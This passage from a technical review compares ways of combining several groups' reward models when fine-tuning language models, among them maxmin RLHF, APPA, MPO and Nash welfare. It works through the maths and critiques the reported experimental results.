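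Part of the analysis also assumes that people's weights are diverse enough to cover every trait. This matters for minorities because, if only the minority cares about a trait, the majority's choices reveal little about it.

Where even K weights are too many to estimate for each person, Park and colleagues sort people into clusters and fit one reward model per cluster. Pooling reduces random error but introduces bias, because people in a cluster don't want exactly the same thing. Suppose a quantity has a standard error of 0.1 when estimated from a minority's 100 comparisons and 0.01 when estimated from 10,000 pooled ones. Pooling gives the minority a more accurate estimate if its true value is within about 0.1 of the pooled value, and a less accurate one otherwise.

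Mukherjee and colleagues also calculate how much data the maxmin objective needs. In their theorem, the number of comparisons grows with 1/Δ⁴, where Δ measures how much the groups' ideal policies differ in randomness. The theorem relies on a lemma that the worst-off group is the one whose ideal policy is most random. But subtracting 10 points from all of a group's scores can make that group the worst-off without changing its ideal policy, so the theorem is not a reliable guide to how much data a developer should collect.

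Like a conservative ensemble, SharedRep-RLHF subtracts a margin for uncertainty from the estimated reward. It uses the same margin for every group, which suits small groups. If each group had its own margin, the smallest group would usually have the widest, so it would look worse off and its unreliable reward model would get even more of the updates.

All the groups in the experiments were simulated, with formulas that computed what each one preferred:

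- Film reviews: the majority wanted short texts, and the minority wanted positive texts that were also fairly short.
- School math: both groups gave correctness a weight of 20%. The rest went to brevity for the majority and to detailed, step-by-step explanation for the minority.
- Dialogue: the majority wanted harmless and helpful replies, and the minority cared only about helpfulness.

The table shows the true average score of whichever group did worse, for minorities of different sizes. The scores are comparable only within a task.

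| Task and method | 1% | 5% | 10% | 15% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, MaxMin-RLHF | 0.445 | 0.567 | 0.592 | – | 0.523 |
| Film reviews, SharedRep-RLHF | 0.687 | 0.670 | 0.706 | – | 0.725 |
| Math, MaxMin-RLHF | 0.239 | 0.137 | 0.194 | 0.317 | 0.296 |
| Math, SharedRep-RLHF | 0.310 | 0.288 | 0.293 | 0.277 | 0.270 |
| Dialogue, MaxMin-RLHF | −0.119 | – | −0.221 | – | – |
| Dialogue, SharedRep-RLHF | −0.329 | – | −0.244 | – | – |

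SharedRep-RLHF did better on film reviews at every minority size. On math it did better only when the minority was 10% or less. On dialogue it did worse. The minority's score rose slightly there, which Mukherjee and colleagues count as a success, but the majority was the worst-off group in that test, and its score fell.

In their AAAI 2026 abstract, Mukherjee and colleagues report a gain of up to 20% in win rate. The figure comes from the math test with a 5% minority, where the minority's win rate against a policy trained on the true rewards rose from 4.9% to 25.3%. With a 20% minority, MaxMin-RLHF was ahead, 31.7% to 22.8%.

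MaxMin-RLHF's 4.9% with a 5% minority looks like an unusually bad run. It reached 19.9% when the minority was 1%, and five times as much minority data shouldn't make its reward model worse. The gain at 5% would be about 5 points if measured against the 19.9% instead.

It is also unclear why sharing helped. Every experiment had two groups and at least two shared traits. One trait can then be the majority's whole reward and another the minority's, so the shared model can represent any pair of separate linear models. If the features φ are fixed, as the theory assumes, both methods have the same best fit to the data, so the gains must come from the training process. For example, stopping after a few passes through the data may leave the minority's reward model closer to the majority's.

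### Shifting weight gradually

Another remedy is to give every group some weight and change the weights slowly. Group Robust Preference Optimization, which Ramesh and colleagues proposed in 2024, does this without a reward model. As Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2026) explain in *APPA*, it extends DPO to a worst-group objective and updates the groups' weights according to their losses. The usual way to do this is to multiply each weight by an exponential of the group's loss L_g and rescale the weights so that they add up to one:

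w_g ← w_g × exp(η L_g) / Σ w_k exp(η L_k)

Suppose two groups start with equal weights and have losses of 0.7 and 0.5. With η = 0.5, the first group's weight rises to 52% after one step and, if the losses stay the same, to 73% after ten. A single noisy measurement therefore changes the weights little, and the other group keeps contributing to training. Ramesh and colleagues tested the method on survey data about opinions in different countries.

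A high loss doesn't always mean that the policy serves a group badly. If a group's annotators choose the same response 90% of the time, the lowest possible average loss is 0.33. If they choose it only 60% of the time, the minimum is 0.67. Even after the inconsistent group's loss reaches this minimum, worst-group training would concentrate on that group unless the model gave the consistent group's preferred response less than about a 51% chance of winning. Subtracting each group's lowest achievable loss would fix this, but that loss is hard to estimate for a small group.

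With explicit rewards, a developer can soften the minimum itself. Park and colleagues use the family

(1/α) × log((1/n) Σ exp(α rᵢ))

The soft version of the minimum becomes the mean at α = 0 and approaches the minimum as α goes to minus infinity. It equals the logarithm of a power mean of the exponentiated scores, so it works with negative scores. Softening reduces the bias from noise. For two equally well-off groups whose scores have errors of σ = 0.2, the minimum underestimates their true score by 0.11 on average, while the soft version with α = −1 underestimates it by about 0.01.

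In APPA, Srewa and colleagues adapt the weights during training. Their setting is federated, which means that each group keeps its preference data on its own computers. A central server sends the policy's answers to all the groups, each group scores them locally from 0 to 1, and only the scores go back. The server keeps a running average h_g of each group's scores, made up of 80% of the old value and 20% of the new one, and sets the weights to

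α_g = exp((1 − h_g)/0.1) / Σ exp((1 − h_k)/0.1)

A group whose average is 0.1 lower than another's gets 2.7 times the weight, and one whose average is 0.2 lower gets 7.4 times the weight. The running average cuts noise that is independent from one iteration to the next to about a third, but it can't remove a lasting error in how a group's scores are calculated.

The reward for an answer is log((1/n) Σ exp(α_g r_g)), which is close to a weighted mean when the weights α_g are small. The changing weights, rather than the exponential formula, protect low-scoring groups. In Park and colleagues' version, a positive α favours high scores.

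APPA returns to a plain mean when a fairness index reaches 0.99. For each question, the index is 1/(1 + c²), where c is the standard deviation of the groups' scores divided by their mean. Two groups that score 0.90 and 0.74 on every question meet this threshold, so the method can stop protecting the lower group while a sizeable gap remains.

The groups were countries in the Pew Research Center's global surveys and demographic groups in a set of US opinion surveys. The targets were a separate model's predictions of each group's answers rather than the raw answers, partly because many countries had answered only some of the questions. Training and evaluation used the same predictions, so the results won't show whether the predictor misjudges a small group.

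In one task, language models with 0.6 to 3 billion parameters ranked the possible answers to a survey question by popularity. They earned credit for each answer they put in the right position, with more credit for the top ones. The table shows the score of the worst-served group before reinforcement learning and after training with each rule.

| Groups and policy | Before | Mean | Minimum | APPA |
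|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countries, Gemma 2B | 0.329 | 0.359 | 0.420 | 0.461 |
| Countries, Llama 3B | 0.450 | 0.417 | 0.431 | 0.487 |
| Countries, Qwen 0.6B | 0.351 | 0.353 | 0.409 | 0.429 |
| US groups, Gemma 2B | 0.318 | 0.309 | 0.312 | 0.315 |
| US groups, Llama 3B | 0.253 | 0.270 | 0.294 | 0.285 |
| US groups, Qwen 0.6B | 0.239 | 0.210 | 0.237 | 0.230 |

Srewa and colleagues report an improvement of up to 28% over the mean, from 0.359 to 0.461 in the first row. The Gemma model scored 0.434 before any fine-tuning, so much of this gain offset an earlier drop. With all three models, APPA was the best rule for countries. For US groups, the rules differed by less than 0.03, and the minimum did slightly better than APPA with two models.

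In a second task, the model predicted the share of people who would choose each answer. With Gemma, the worst-served country scored 0.843 under APPA, compared with 0.812 under mean aggregation and 0.808 under minimum aggregation. Both tasks use multiple-choice questions; Srewa and colleagues leave longer answers to future work.

### Mixing finished policies

MPO combines policies already trained for single preferences, using the weighted geometric mean described earlier. Wang and colleagues choose the weights λ that minimize the average of log Z(x, λ) over prompts, where

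Z(x, λ) = Σ_y π₁(y|x)^λ₁ × … × π_K(y|x)^λ_K

Z is 1 if all the policies are identical and shrinks as they diverge. In the earlier example with two groups that want response A 90% and 10% of the time, equal weights give Z = 0.6, the lowest value for any choice of weights, and the mixture gives A a probability of 50%.

MPO also normalizes each reward by subtracting β log Z_u, where Z_u is the normalizing constant of π_u, the optimal policy for that reward alone. Group u's reward minus the KL penalty then equals −β KL(π ‖ π_u), the negative of its alignment gap. MPO therefore minimizes the largest gap between what a group gets and what it would get from its own best policy. Subtracting the constant removes the arbitrary zero of each reward model but not differences in scale.

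To find the weights, the algorithm samples responses from the reference policy, estimates how Z changes with each weight, and adjusts the weights by small multiplicative steps. This takes much less compute than reinforcement learning because there are only a few weights to update.

Wang and colleagues tested MPO on Qwen 2.5 7B, using helpfulness, harmlessness and humour as objectives to stand in for groups with different preferences. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 judged the responses. The table shows the lowest of the three win rates against the reference policy, excluding ties. Reward Soups, another baseline, averages the weights of the three trained networks.

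| Method | β = 0.1 | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| MPO | 46.3% | 53.1% |
| Reward Soups | 44.8% | 50.0% |
| MaxMin-RLHF | 44.6% | 46.1% |

MPO did best in both cases, but at β = 0.1 it still lost to the reference policy on helpfulness. The training signals also differed in the comparison with MaxMin-RLHF, since MPO mixed policies trained with DPO and MaxMin-RLHF used ready-made reward models. At β = 0.1, the weight on the humour policy fell to almost zero, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the harmlessness policy already earning a high enough humour reward.

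Mixing policies can't correct one that was trained on too little data. If a small group's policy has learned the wrong preference, MPO will protect that preference. MPO also needs several policies in memory, and adding an objective requires recomputing the mixing weights.

### Choosing among responses without retraining

Developers who can't retrain the policy can apply the worst-case rule when it answers. Group-robust best-of-K is best-of-n sampling with the lowest group score as the criterion:

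choose the y among y₁, …, y_K that maximizes min over groups u of r_u(x, y)

With 16 responses and four groups, this takes 16 generations and 64 scores per prompt. Adding a group requires only another reward model. As with any per-response minimum, the reward models must share a zero point for each prompt.

The number of responses needed depends on how often the policy writes one that is acceptable to every group. If 1% of its responses are acceptable to every group, 16 samples contain at least one 15% of the time, and 100 samples 63% of the time.

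As in any best-of-n search, the chosen response's score tends to be too high. If 16 responses are equally good for two groups and the scores have independent normal errors with standard deviation σ, the chosen response's lowest score is too high by 0.85σ on average. If one small group always has the lowest score, the choice depends only on that group's reward model, and the average error rises to 1.77σ. The error grows with the number of responses, K, so K should stay small when a group has little data. The comparisons by Mukherjee, Srewa and Wang and their colleagues don't include this method, so they don't show how it performs against training.

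### Groups that misreport to gain influence

Under a rule that favours the worst-off group, a group can gain by appearing worse off than it is. Suppose a policy gives response A with probability p, group 1's reward is p, and group 2's is 1 − p. If both groups report honestly, the maxmin policy sets p to 0.5. If group 2 reports every score 0.4 points too low, the reported rewards are equal at p = 0.3, and group 2's true reward rises from 0.5 to 0.7.

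This trick does not work against the mean, but exaggerating scores does. If group 2 doubles its scores, the total becomes p + 2(1 − p), which is highest when the policy never gives A.

APPA is vulnerable to groups that under-report their scores, because the server sees only the scores. A group that under-reports every score by 0.2 points gets up to 7.4 times the weight of an equally satisfied group that reports accurately. Checking the scores would require access to the private data that the federated design protects.

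Annotators who only compare responses can't lower all their scores at once, and standardizing the reward models removes the simplest form of both tricks. But annotators can still misstate their choices. Under maxmin, a group of 100 people can have as much influence as a group of 900, so people in the majority could also gain by giving answers that place them in a small group.

Park and colleagues compare the problem to online ratings, where users give extreme scores to pull the average towards their own opinion. In their mathematical model, rational annotators report how strongly they favour each answer by dividing 100% among the options. Each annotator wants the combined opinion to be close to their own, but also wants to keep down a cost that depends on what they report. Park and colleagues design this cost so that honesty is the best strategy whatever the others do.

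The standard way to achieve this, from auction theory, is to charge each person for the loss their report causes everyone else. Suppose two annotators each value style A one point more than style B, and a third prefers B by one point. If all three report honestly, A wins. If the third claims a preference of three points, B wins, but the third must pay the two points that the others lose. Since the third gains only one point from B, exaggerating leaves them one point worse off than reporting honestly.

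Such charges work for rules that maximize a total, so they don't carry over directly to maxmin. They also fail if people coordinate. Suppose two annotators each gain one point from B, while everyone else gains three points in total from A. If both claim a gain of four points, B wins and neither pays anything, because either claim alone would have been enough for B to win.

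## Maximizing Nash welfare across groups

Maxmin puts all its weight on one group at a time, so one noisy or misreported score can dominate training. Nash welfare gives every group some weight, and more to groups that have gained less. A group can't gain influence by doubling all its scores or lowering them all by the same amount, as long as its disagreement point comes from the same reports. Other kinds of misreporting can still benefit a group, and Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that later work found their Nash-welfare method open to strategic reporting.

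### The training signal

Let gᵢ = vᵢ(π) − dᵢ be the gain of group i, its expected reward minus its disagreement point. The derivative of log g is 1/g, so

∇ Σ log gᵢ = Σ (1/gᵢ) ∇vᵢ

The gradient of an expected reward is ∇vᵢ = E[rᵢ(x, y) ∇log π(y|x)], which gives

∇ Σ log gᵢ = E[s(x, y) ∇log π(y|x)], where s(x, y) = Σ rᵢ(x, y) / gᵢ

Ordinary reinforcement learning follows the same gradient for a reward s. Developers can therefore use PPO or GRPO with a weighted sum, provided they update the weights as the gains change:

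1. Sample responses to a batch of prompts and score them with every group's reward model.
2. Average each group's scores and subtract its disagreement point to get its gain.
3. Divide each group's scores by its gain and add the results.
4. Update the policy on this sum, with the usual KL penalty.

Suppose a policy gives three responses equally often. Measured from the disagreement points, response A is worth 7 to group 1 and 0 to group 2, B is worth 5 and 1, and C is worth 0 and 2. The average gains are 4 and 1, so the Nash weights are 1/4 and 1, or 0.2 and 0.8 after rescaling to sum to 1.

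Lu and Jiang (2026) prove in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* that a small update changes an expected reward by roughly the step size times the covariance between that reward and the combined score. The table applies this result with a step size of 0.1. The columns for A, B and C show how far each response's combined score is above or below the average.

| Rule | Weights | A | B | C | Change for group 1 | Change for group 2 |
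|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.5, 0.5 | +1.0 | +0.5 | −1.5 | +0.32 | −0.08 |
| Nash welfare | 0.2, 0.8 | −0.2 | +0.2 | 0 | −0.013 | +0.007 |
| Maxmin | 0, 1 | −1.0 | 0 | +1.0 | −0.23 | +0.07 |

The mean favours A, which is worthless to group 2, and maxmin favours C, which is worthless to group 1. Nash welfare favours B. If training continues to the end without a KL penalty, the mean gives groups 1 and 2 gains of 7 and 0, and Nash welfare gives them 5 and 1. Under maxmin, the model produces B a third of the time and C the rest, so each group gains 1.67.

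Nash welfare in effect compares percentage changes. If group 1 has a gain of 4 and group 2 has a gain of 1, a loss of 0.04 for group 1 is 1% of its gain, so Nash welfare increases only if group 2 gains more than 0.01. The mean increases only if group 2 gains more than 0.04, while the maxmin objective increases with any improvement for group 2.

The weights also change smoothly. If the gains move to 3.5 and 1.5, the Nash weights become 0.3 and 0.7, while the maxmin weights stay at 0 and 1 until the other group has the smaller gain. This should reduce the switching that makes maxmin training unstable.

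The training signal also weakens as the gains grow. When both gains double, both weights halve, so a KL penalty with a fixed β becomes twice as strong relative to the reward term. Maximizing the geometric mean of the gains, as Zhong and colleagues do, avoids this. For two groups, its gradient multiplies each weight by half the geometric mean, so the weights are 0.25 and 1 whether the gains are 4 and 1 or 8 and 2.

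### When a gain is close to zero

A group's weight is 10 when its gain is 0.1 and 100 when its gain is 0.01. With gains of 4 and 0.1, the second group has 98% of the total weight, so Nash welfare behaves almost like maxmin.

Noise in the estimated gains makes this worse. If a group's true gain is 0.05 and the estimate has a standard error of 0.1, the estimate is negative 31% of the time. The formula then gives the group a negative weight, and the update lowers the reward of a group that has gained almost nothing. Noise also inflates the average weight when gains are clearly positive. If the estimate of a gain of 1 is 0.7 half the time and 1.3 the other half, the weight averages 1.10 instead of 1.

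A simple safeguard is to put a floor under the denominator:

wᵢ = 1 / max(gᵢ, ε)

With ε = 0.25, no weight exceeds 4. A group whose gain is below the floor keeps this maximum weight, even if the gain is negative. The floor is equivalent to replacing the logarithm below ε with a straight line of slope 1/ε.

If the disagreement points come from the reference policy, every gain is zero at the start. All groups then have the maximum weight, so training begins as if maximizing the plain mean. The floor also makes the objective somewhat dependent on scale again, because a group with larger scores rises above ε sooner. Setting ε as a fraction of each group's standard deviation would fix this.

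Zhong and colleagues add a constant C₀ to every group's rewards, which also limits the weights. The constant changes every group's weight, whereas a floor leaves the weights of groups above it unchanged. With gains of 4 and 1, for example, adding 5 to both changes the weights from 20% and 80% to 40% and 60%.

### Learning the rewards and the policy from fixed data

Zhong and colleagues first circulated their theory in March 2024 and have since revised it. They assume that a developer has a fixed set of comparisons, knows which group made each one, and must choose one policy for everyone.

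The method first fits all the groups' reward models jointly. As in SharedRep-RLHF, the groups share r traits, extracted from d features of a response, and each group has its own r weights. The method then builds a confidence region around each group's estimated reward and scores a policy by the lowest Nash welfare within these regions. Because every value is positive, this score is the product of each group's lowest plausible value.

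Suppose the estimated values for two groups are 4 and 1 under policy P, each with a margin of 0.5. Under policy Q they are 3.5 with a margin of 0.2 and 0.9 with a margin of 0.1. P has the higher estimated product, 4 compared with 3.15. After subtracting the margins, Q has the higher product, 3.3 × 0.8 = 2.64 compared with 3.5 × 0.5 = 1.75. The method selects Q because the second group's value is estimated more precisely under Q than under P.

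With M groups and n comparisons from each, the error in each group's reward is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most a constant times

√((r² + d r² (log d)/M + log(M/δ)) / n)

As in Park and colleagues' analysis, error in a group's own weights (the r² term) shrinks only as that group provides more data. Error in the shared traits (the next term) also shrinks as the number of groups grows. The chosen policy's shortfall in Nash welfare is at most the same bound multiplied by a factor that measures how well the data cover the best policy's responses.

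Fitting each reward model separately would replace the first two terms with about d. Assuming similar constants, the shared limit for 1,280 features and 16 traits is lower only with more than about 2,300 groups. With 3 traits, the threshold is about 65 groups. The theorem therefore doesn't show that sharing helps a developer with two or five groups, although it may help in practice. The theorem also requires n to be much larger than d, so it doesn't cover a group with 1,000 comparisons and 1,280 features, even though such a group has the most to gain from sharing.

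Zhong and colleagues prove the same limit for the mean and the minimum as for Nash welfare. It holds for all three because small errors in the groups' values cause only proportionally small errors in each measure, if every value stays above a fixed positive level. Quadrupling the data halves the limit for each rule, so the choice of rule mainly determines what the policy is good at, not how fast learning improves with more data.

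Rules with the same asymptotic rate can still have different errors, because the rate leaves out constants. If two groups have values of 4 and 0.04, the geometric mean is 0.4. Overestimating the second value by 0.01 raises the geometric mean by about 0.047, the minimum by 0.01, and the arithmetic mean by 0.005. Nash welfare can therefore need more data than the other rules when one group's value is close to zero. A larger C₀ reduces this sensitivity but also weakens the protection for that group.

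They also prove that no method can guarantee a shortfall smaller than a constant times √(r/n), with the same measure of coverage. The upper bound for their own method is larger by a factor of at least √r, so it isn't clear whether the method uses the data as efficiently as possible.

A further result is that no alternative policy can raise one group's value by more than a small percentage without lowering another's. This percentage shrinks as n grows, but its limit is proportional to the number of groups.

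### What the proofs leave out

The guarantees compare the chosen policy only with deterministic policies, which always give the same response to a prompt. A language model can randomize, and a mixture of responses may give higher Nash welfare than any single one. The main analysis also omits the KL penalty. Zhong and colleagues expect the results to extend to training with a penalty, though with an extra term.

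The theory assumes that each reward is a linear function of known features, that the groups' preferences together involve all r traits, and that annotators answer honestly. Real groups may overlap or change their preferences, and Zhong and colleagues leave both problems open. Every group counts equally, whatever its size. The results hold only for a given C₀. The search for the best pessimistic policy takes a lot of computation. Zhong and colleagues suggest approximating it with policy-gradient methods but have not done this for a language model.

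The simulation had three prompts, nine possible responses and 24 groups in three clusters of eight, with 24 features and 3 traits. The minimum number of comparisons per group ranged from 150 to 3,000 depending on the setting, with 100 runs per setting. Joint learning came closer to the best Nash welfare than fitting each group separately, at every amount of data. Two pooled reward models, including one that weighted every group equally, still fell far short of the best Nash welfare with the most data.

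The simulated policies also did better than the pooled ones on both the mean and the minimum. This supports keeping the groups' rewards separate, but it isn't a comparison of aggregation rules, because every policy with separate rewards maximized Nash welfare.

### Experiments on language models

There is much less evidence from language models for Nash welfare than for maxmin. Chakraborty, Mukherjee, Srewa and their colleagues all trained language models to help the worst-off of several simulated groups. The three experiments below test related methods, but none trains a language model on the product of several groups' gains. Williams tried a Nash product among other rules, and Bakker and colleagues used power means in 2022 to fine-tune a model towards consensus.

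Xiong and Singh cover the whole family of power means in theory. Their method sets a target level c and looks for a policy whose expected rewards, after the KL penalty, have a power mean of at least c. Each round takes four steps:

1. Measure the current value for each group or objective.
2. Find the nearest combination of values that meets the target.
3. Use the differences between the two as weights, rescaled to add up to one.
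4. Find the best policy for that weighted sum.

For Nash welfare with two groups and c = 3, the target set contains every pair of values whose product is at least 9. If the current values are 4 and 1, the nearest point in the set is about (4.46, 2.02). The differences are 0.46 and 1.02, and dividing each by their sum gives weights of 0.31 and 0.69. The weights are proportional to the reciprocals of the target values, not the current values, so they stay moderate even when a group's current value is zero. For example, current values of 4 and 0 give weights of 0.28 and 0.72.

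The target c has to be realistic. If c is 100, both weights are close to 0.5 and the method behaves like the mean. If c is below what the policy already achieves, there is nothing left to improve. The error bound for the version that collects new comparisons during training also fails for Nash welfare, because it depends on 1/p, which is infinite at p = 0.

Xiong and Singh tested the method on Llama 2 7B, which they first fine-tuned on Anthropic's dialogue data. They used PPO to train a separate policy for each of three ready-made reward models, which scored harmlessness, helpfulness and humour. They then mixed these policies without further training, adjusting the weights over seven rounds and estimating the expected rewards from 100 samples.

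The tests set p to 0.5, halfway between the mean and Nash welfare, or to minus infinity, which gives the minimum. The table shows the distance from the target at p = 0.5 with both objectives given equal importance. Lower is better.

| Method | Harmlessness and helpfulness | Harmlessness and humour |
|---|---|---|
| Projection, adjusted weights | 0.015 | 0.720 |
| Same kind of mixture, fixed weights | 0.103 | 0.723 |
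| Reward Soups | 0.078 | 0.882 |
| Training on the power mean of each response's scores | 1.314 | 1.970 |

Projection came closest to the target in nine of ten settings with different importance weights. The comparison favours it, because the other mixing methods don't try to minimize the distance to the target. Its lead over fixed weights was usually small on harmlessness and humour.

Training directly on the power mean did worst in nine of the ten settings. Xiong and Singh replaced negative scores with zero and suspect that this removed the gradient wherever a score was negative. If so, the result is practical evidence against flattening the Nash objective at low gains.

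### Bargaining over gradients

Nash-MTL, which Navon and colleagues introduced for multi-task learning in 2022, applies Nash's bargaining solution to each update rather than to the rewards. It looks for an update Δ of limited length that maximizes

Σ log(∇vᵢ · Δ)

The product ∇vᵢ · Δ is roughly how much the update improves objective i, and the disagreement point is no update. The solution is a weighted sum of the gradients, with each weight proportional to 1/(∇vᵢ · Δ). If two gradients are at right angles and have lengths 4 and 1, their weights are in the ratio 1 to 4, so both objectives contribute equally to the update.

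Each weight depends on how much the current update helps an objective, not on how much that objective has gained so far, so a group that is far behind gets no extra weight. Nash-MTL therefore divides the progress of each step among the objectives and can end at a different policy from one that maximizes the product of total gains. If two gradients point in opposite directions, no update helps both objectives. The method also needs a separate gradient for each objective, which increases the computation needed for training.

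Lu and Jiang compared Nash-MTL with eight other established methods and with their own method, COVER, which raises an objective's weight when the covariance between its reward and the training signal falls below a set level. They used a version of REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient algorithm, for the main runs and repeated one set of experiments with GRPO.

In a test of instruction following with Qwen2.5 1.5B, the three objectives were simple formulas. Constraint following was the share of checkable instructions that a response satisfied. "Helpfulness" was the response's word count divided by 150, capped at 1. Conciseness was 1 if the response was shorter than the running average length in training and 0 otherwise. The table gives averages over three runs, and the last column is their product.

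| Method | Helpfulness | Constraint following | Conciseness | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MGDA | 1.000 | 0.541 | 0.959 | 0.52 |
| GradNorm | 0.921 | 0.675 | 0.772 | 0.48 |
| FAMO | 0.998 | 0.485 | 0.987 | 0.48 |
| COVER | 0.729 | 0.714 | 0.890 | 0.46 |
| Dynamic weights | 0.718 | 0.707 | 0.899 | 0.46 |
| Equal weights | 0.715 | 0.693 | 0.904 | 0.45 |
| Nash-MTL | 0.628 | 0.674 | 0.961 | 0.41 |
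| Lagrangian | 0.736 | 0.755 | 0.582 | 0.32 |
| PAMA | 0.969 | 0.258 | 0.068 | 0.02 |
| Tchebycheff | 0.000 | 0.241 | 1.000 | 0.00 |

Nash-MTL ranked seventh of ten by the product of scores and fifth by the lowest score. Equal weights beat it on everything except conciseness. Its helpfulness had a standard deviation of 0.31 over the three runs, compared with 0.03 for equal weights, so its exact rank means little. Helpfulness was about 0.75 before training, and on average Nash-MTL made it worse.

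Lu and Jiang also trained models on math problems, with accuracy, clarity and conciseness as objectives. They looked for interference, defined as a clear fall in one objective from its peak while another improves. In two Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 billion parameters, accuracy fell at least 10 percentage points from its peak under Nash-MTL and every other established method except PAMA, under which the models barely learned. They found the same interference with GRPO.

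Nash-MTL did better on Qwen3 1.7B. With REINFORCE, it improved all three objectives, while under equal weights accuracy fell 20 points from its peak. But most of the other methods also improved all three, and with GRPO equal weights no longer caused interference. The training curves come from single runs and suggest, at most, that Nash-MTL can avoid a failure of fixed weights on some models.

Nothing in these tests represents groups of people. Every reward was a fixed rule except for a toxicity classifier in one safety test, so the results also don't show how errors in learned reward models affect Nash-MTL.

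### A product of user and model welfare

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *GTALIGN*, train a language model on a product of two scores, one for the user's welfare, U, and one for the model's, L. For each response, the reward is

√(U × L)

This reward is the geometric mean of the two scores, with zero as the disagreement point. A response with U = 0.25 and L = 1 gets a reward of 0.5, the same as a response that scores 0.5 on both, although its average score is higher (0.625 versus 0.5). Reinforcement learning uses only the value of the reward, so the method never has to divide by a gain.

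The two parties are the user and the model, not conflicting groups of users. The user's welfare is 50% answer quality, with the rest for short responses and little reasoning time. The model's welfare is 40% answer quality, 20% short responses and 40% following a prescribed form of reasoning, in which the model writes out a table of payoffs for itself and the user and chooses the action with the highest geometric mean. The developers chose the goals that make up the model's "welfare", and much of it overlaps with the user's.

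Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5 3B on questions from four sources: math problems, writing tasks, ambiguous questions and safety prompts. A larger model, Qwen3 32B, judged the answers that could not be checked automatically. The comparison that comes closest to testing the choice of rule is with a model trained on the equal-weight average of U and L.

| Task | U and L, trained on the average | U and L, trained on the product | Geometric mean, average | Geometric mean, product |
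|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math | 0.292, 0.626 | 0.417, 0.611 | 0.426 | 0.500 |
| Writing | 0.397, 0.780 | 0.465, 0.753 | 0.554 | 0.590 |
| Ambiguous questions | 0.618, 0.798 | 0.656, 0.816 | 0.701 | 0.731 |
| Safety | 0.620, 0.804 | 0.622, 0.824 | 0.682 | 0.714 |

The product reward gave a higher geometric mean on all four tasks, mostly by raising the user's lower score. Zhu and colleagues report an average improvement of 7.2% over the best alternative on each task.

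The product-trained model also had a higher sum of U and L than the average-trained model on every task, for example 1.03 to 0.92 on math. A fully optimized policy trained on the average should have the higher sum, at least on prompts like those in training. Some of the difference therefore probably comes from how well each training run went rather than from the rule's trade-off. The product may be easier to learn from, or the average-trained run may have gone badly by chance.

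The safety results are also hard to interpret. The answer-quality score was 0.980 with the product and 0.609 with the average, but a separate analysis of the same models' behaviour suggests a much smaller improvement, with accuracies of 97.3% and 94.3%.

Three people rated answers to 20 questions from each source on a scale of 1 to 5. The model trained on the product averaged 4.15, compared with 3.73 after supervised training alone and 3.46 for the original model. They didn't rate the model trained on the average, so these ratings show that the whole method helped, but not whether multiplying worked better than averaging.

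### Nash welfare and Nash equilibrium

Nash Learning from Human Feedback is named after the Nash equilibrium, a different idea from Nash welfare by the same mathematician. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player can do better by changing only their own strategy. Here the players are two policies, and the objective of each is to produce the response that annotators prefer. The method needs no reward scores or disagreement point, and it doesn't measure how much each group gains.

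Suppose 70 people want response A and 30 want response B, and each values their favourite at 1 and the other at 0. The equilibrium policy always gives A, because A wins 70% of comparisons with B. If Nash welfare counts each group's gain once, the policy maximizes p(1 − p), where p is the probability of A, and gives each response half the time. If it counts every person separately, the policy maximizes 70 log p + 30 log(1 − p) and gives A 70% of the time.

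Zhong and colleagues use both ideas. When people's preferences are cyclic (A beats B, B beats C and C beats A), no reward scores can represent them, so Nash welfare cannot be calculated. In that case, they average the groups' preferences and look for a policy that no other beats. If the preferences of one or two groups fit a reward model, this policy matches the one that maximizes the mean, so it does not protect a minority as Nash welfare does.

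An equilibrium can be worse for both parties than another outcome. In an example from Zhu and colleagues, a user asks a vague question and the model answers it directly, which gives each a payoff of 1. Neither can do better by changing alone, so this is an equilibrium. If the user gave more detail and the model offered a fuller answer with follow-up questions, each would get 3, and the product of the payoffs would rise from 1 to 9.

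## Testing whether the choice of rule made a difference

Many of the gains reported so far could have come from something other than the aggregation rule, such as MaxMin-RLHF's separate reward models. Testing whether the rule helped requires a comparison in which only the rule differs.

### Controls that isolate the rule

The basic control is a second policy trained on the mean of the same reward models. Suppose the worst-off group scores 0.40 with a pooled reward model, 0.50 with the mean of separate models and 0.52 with their minimum. The full method raises the score by 0.12, but only 0.02 of that comes from using the minimum instead of the mean.

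Researchers should also compare the policies at the same divergence from the reference policy, because the same β does not move every policy equally far. Suppose two reward models give independent, normally distributed scores with a standard deviation of 1. With β = 1, the best policy under their mean has a KL divergence of 0.25 nats, while the best policy under their minimum has a divergence of 0.32 nats. Since true quality changes with divergence, the minimum could look better or worse only because its policy moved further. Researchers can tune β for each rule until the divergences match, or plot each group's score against divergence.

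Each group needs its own result, with an interval that covers variation between training runs as well as between prompts. MaxMin-RLHF based its win rates on 50 prompts, too few for a precise estimate even if variation between runs is ignored. If a score has a standard deviation of 0.02 across otherwise identical runs, three runs per rule give a 95% interval of about ±0.045 for the difference between two rules.

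A policy trained on the mean should have the highest average score, so a rule that protects the worst-off group will normally lower the average. If the average rises as well, the improvement may be due to better training rather than the rule. Training on each group's reward alone, as Zhu and colleagues did for the user's and the model's welfare, also helps because it shows how much each party could have gained.

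### Seven rules for twelve principles

Williams compared more rules than anyone else discussed here. In Williams's method, MORLAIF, GPT-3.5-Turbo supplies the comparisons for each principle, and PPO trains the policy on the combined score. Using twelve models might help regardless of what each one measures, so Williams also trained twelve ordinary preference models, without dividing the principles among them, and combined their scores with the same rules.

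One test measured how often each rule gave the higher combined score to the response that people had preferred in Anthropic's dialogue data. All the rules tested were about equally accurate, and all beat a single preference model. Williams left out the uncertainty-weighted score, reasoning that it differs from a weighted mean only in the size of the training steps. But its variance penalty can also change which response scores higher, as it did in the earlier three-response example.

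In the other test, GPT-4-Turbo compared answers from GPT-2-medium policies trained with the different rules. All these policies were much better than one trained on a single preference model, but the differences between the rules were indistinguishable from noise.

GPT-4-Turbo judged only which answer was better overall. Taking the minimum is meant to raise the score on the weakest principle, and a policy could do that, lose a little on the others, and still tie overall. Separate scores for each principle would have been a better test. The rules should differ on sycophancy, for example, because only the weighted mean gave the sycophancy reward model a negative weight.

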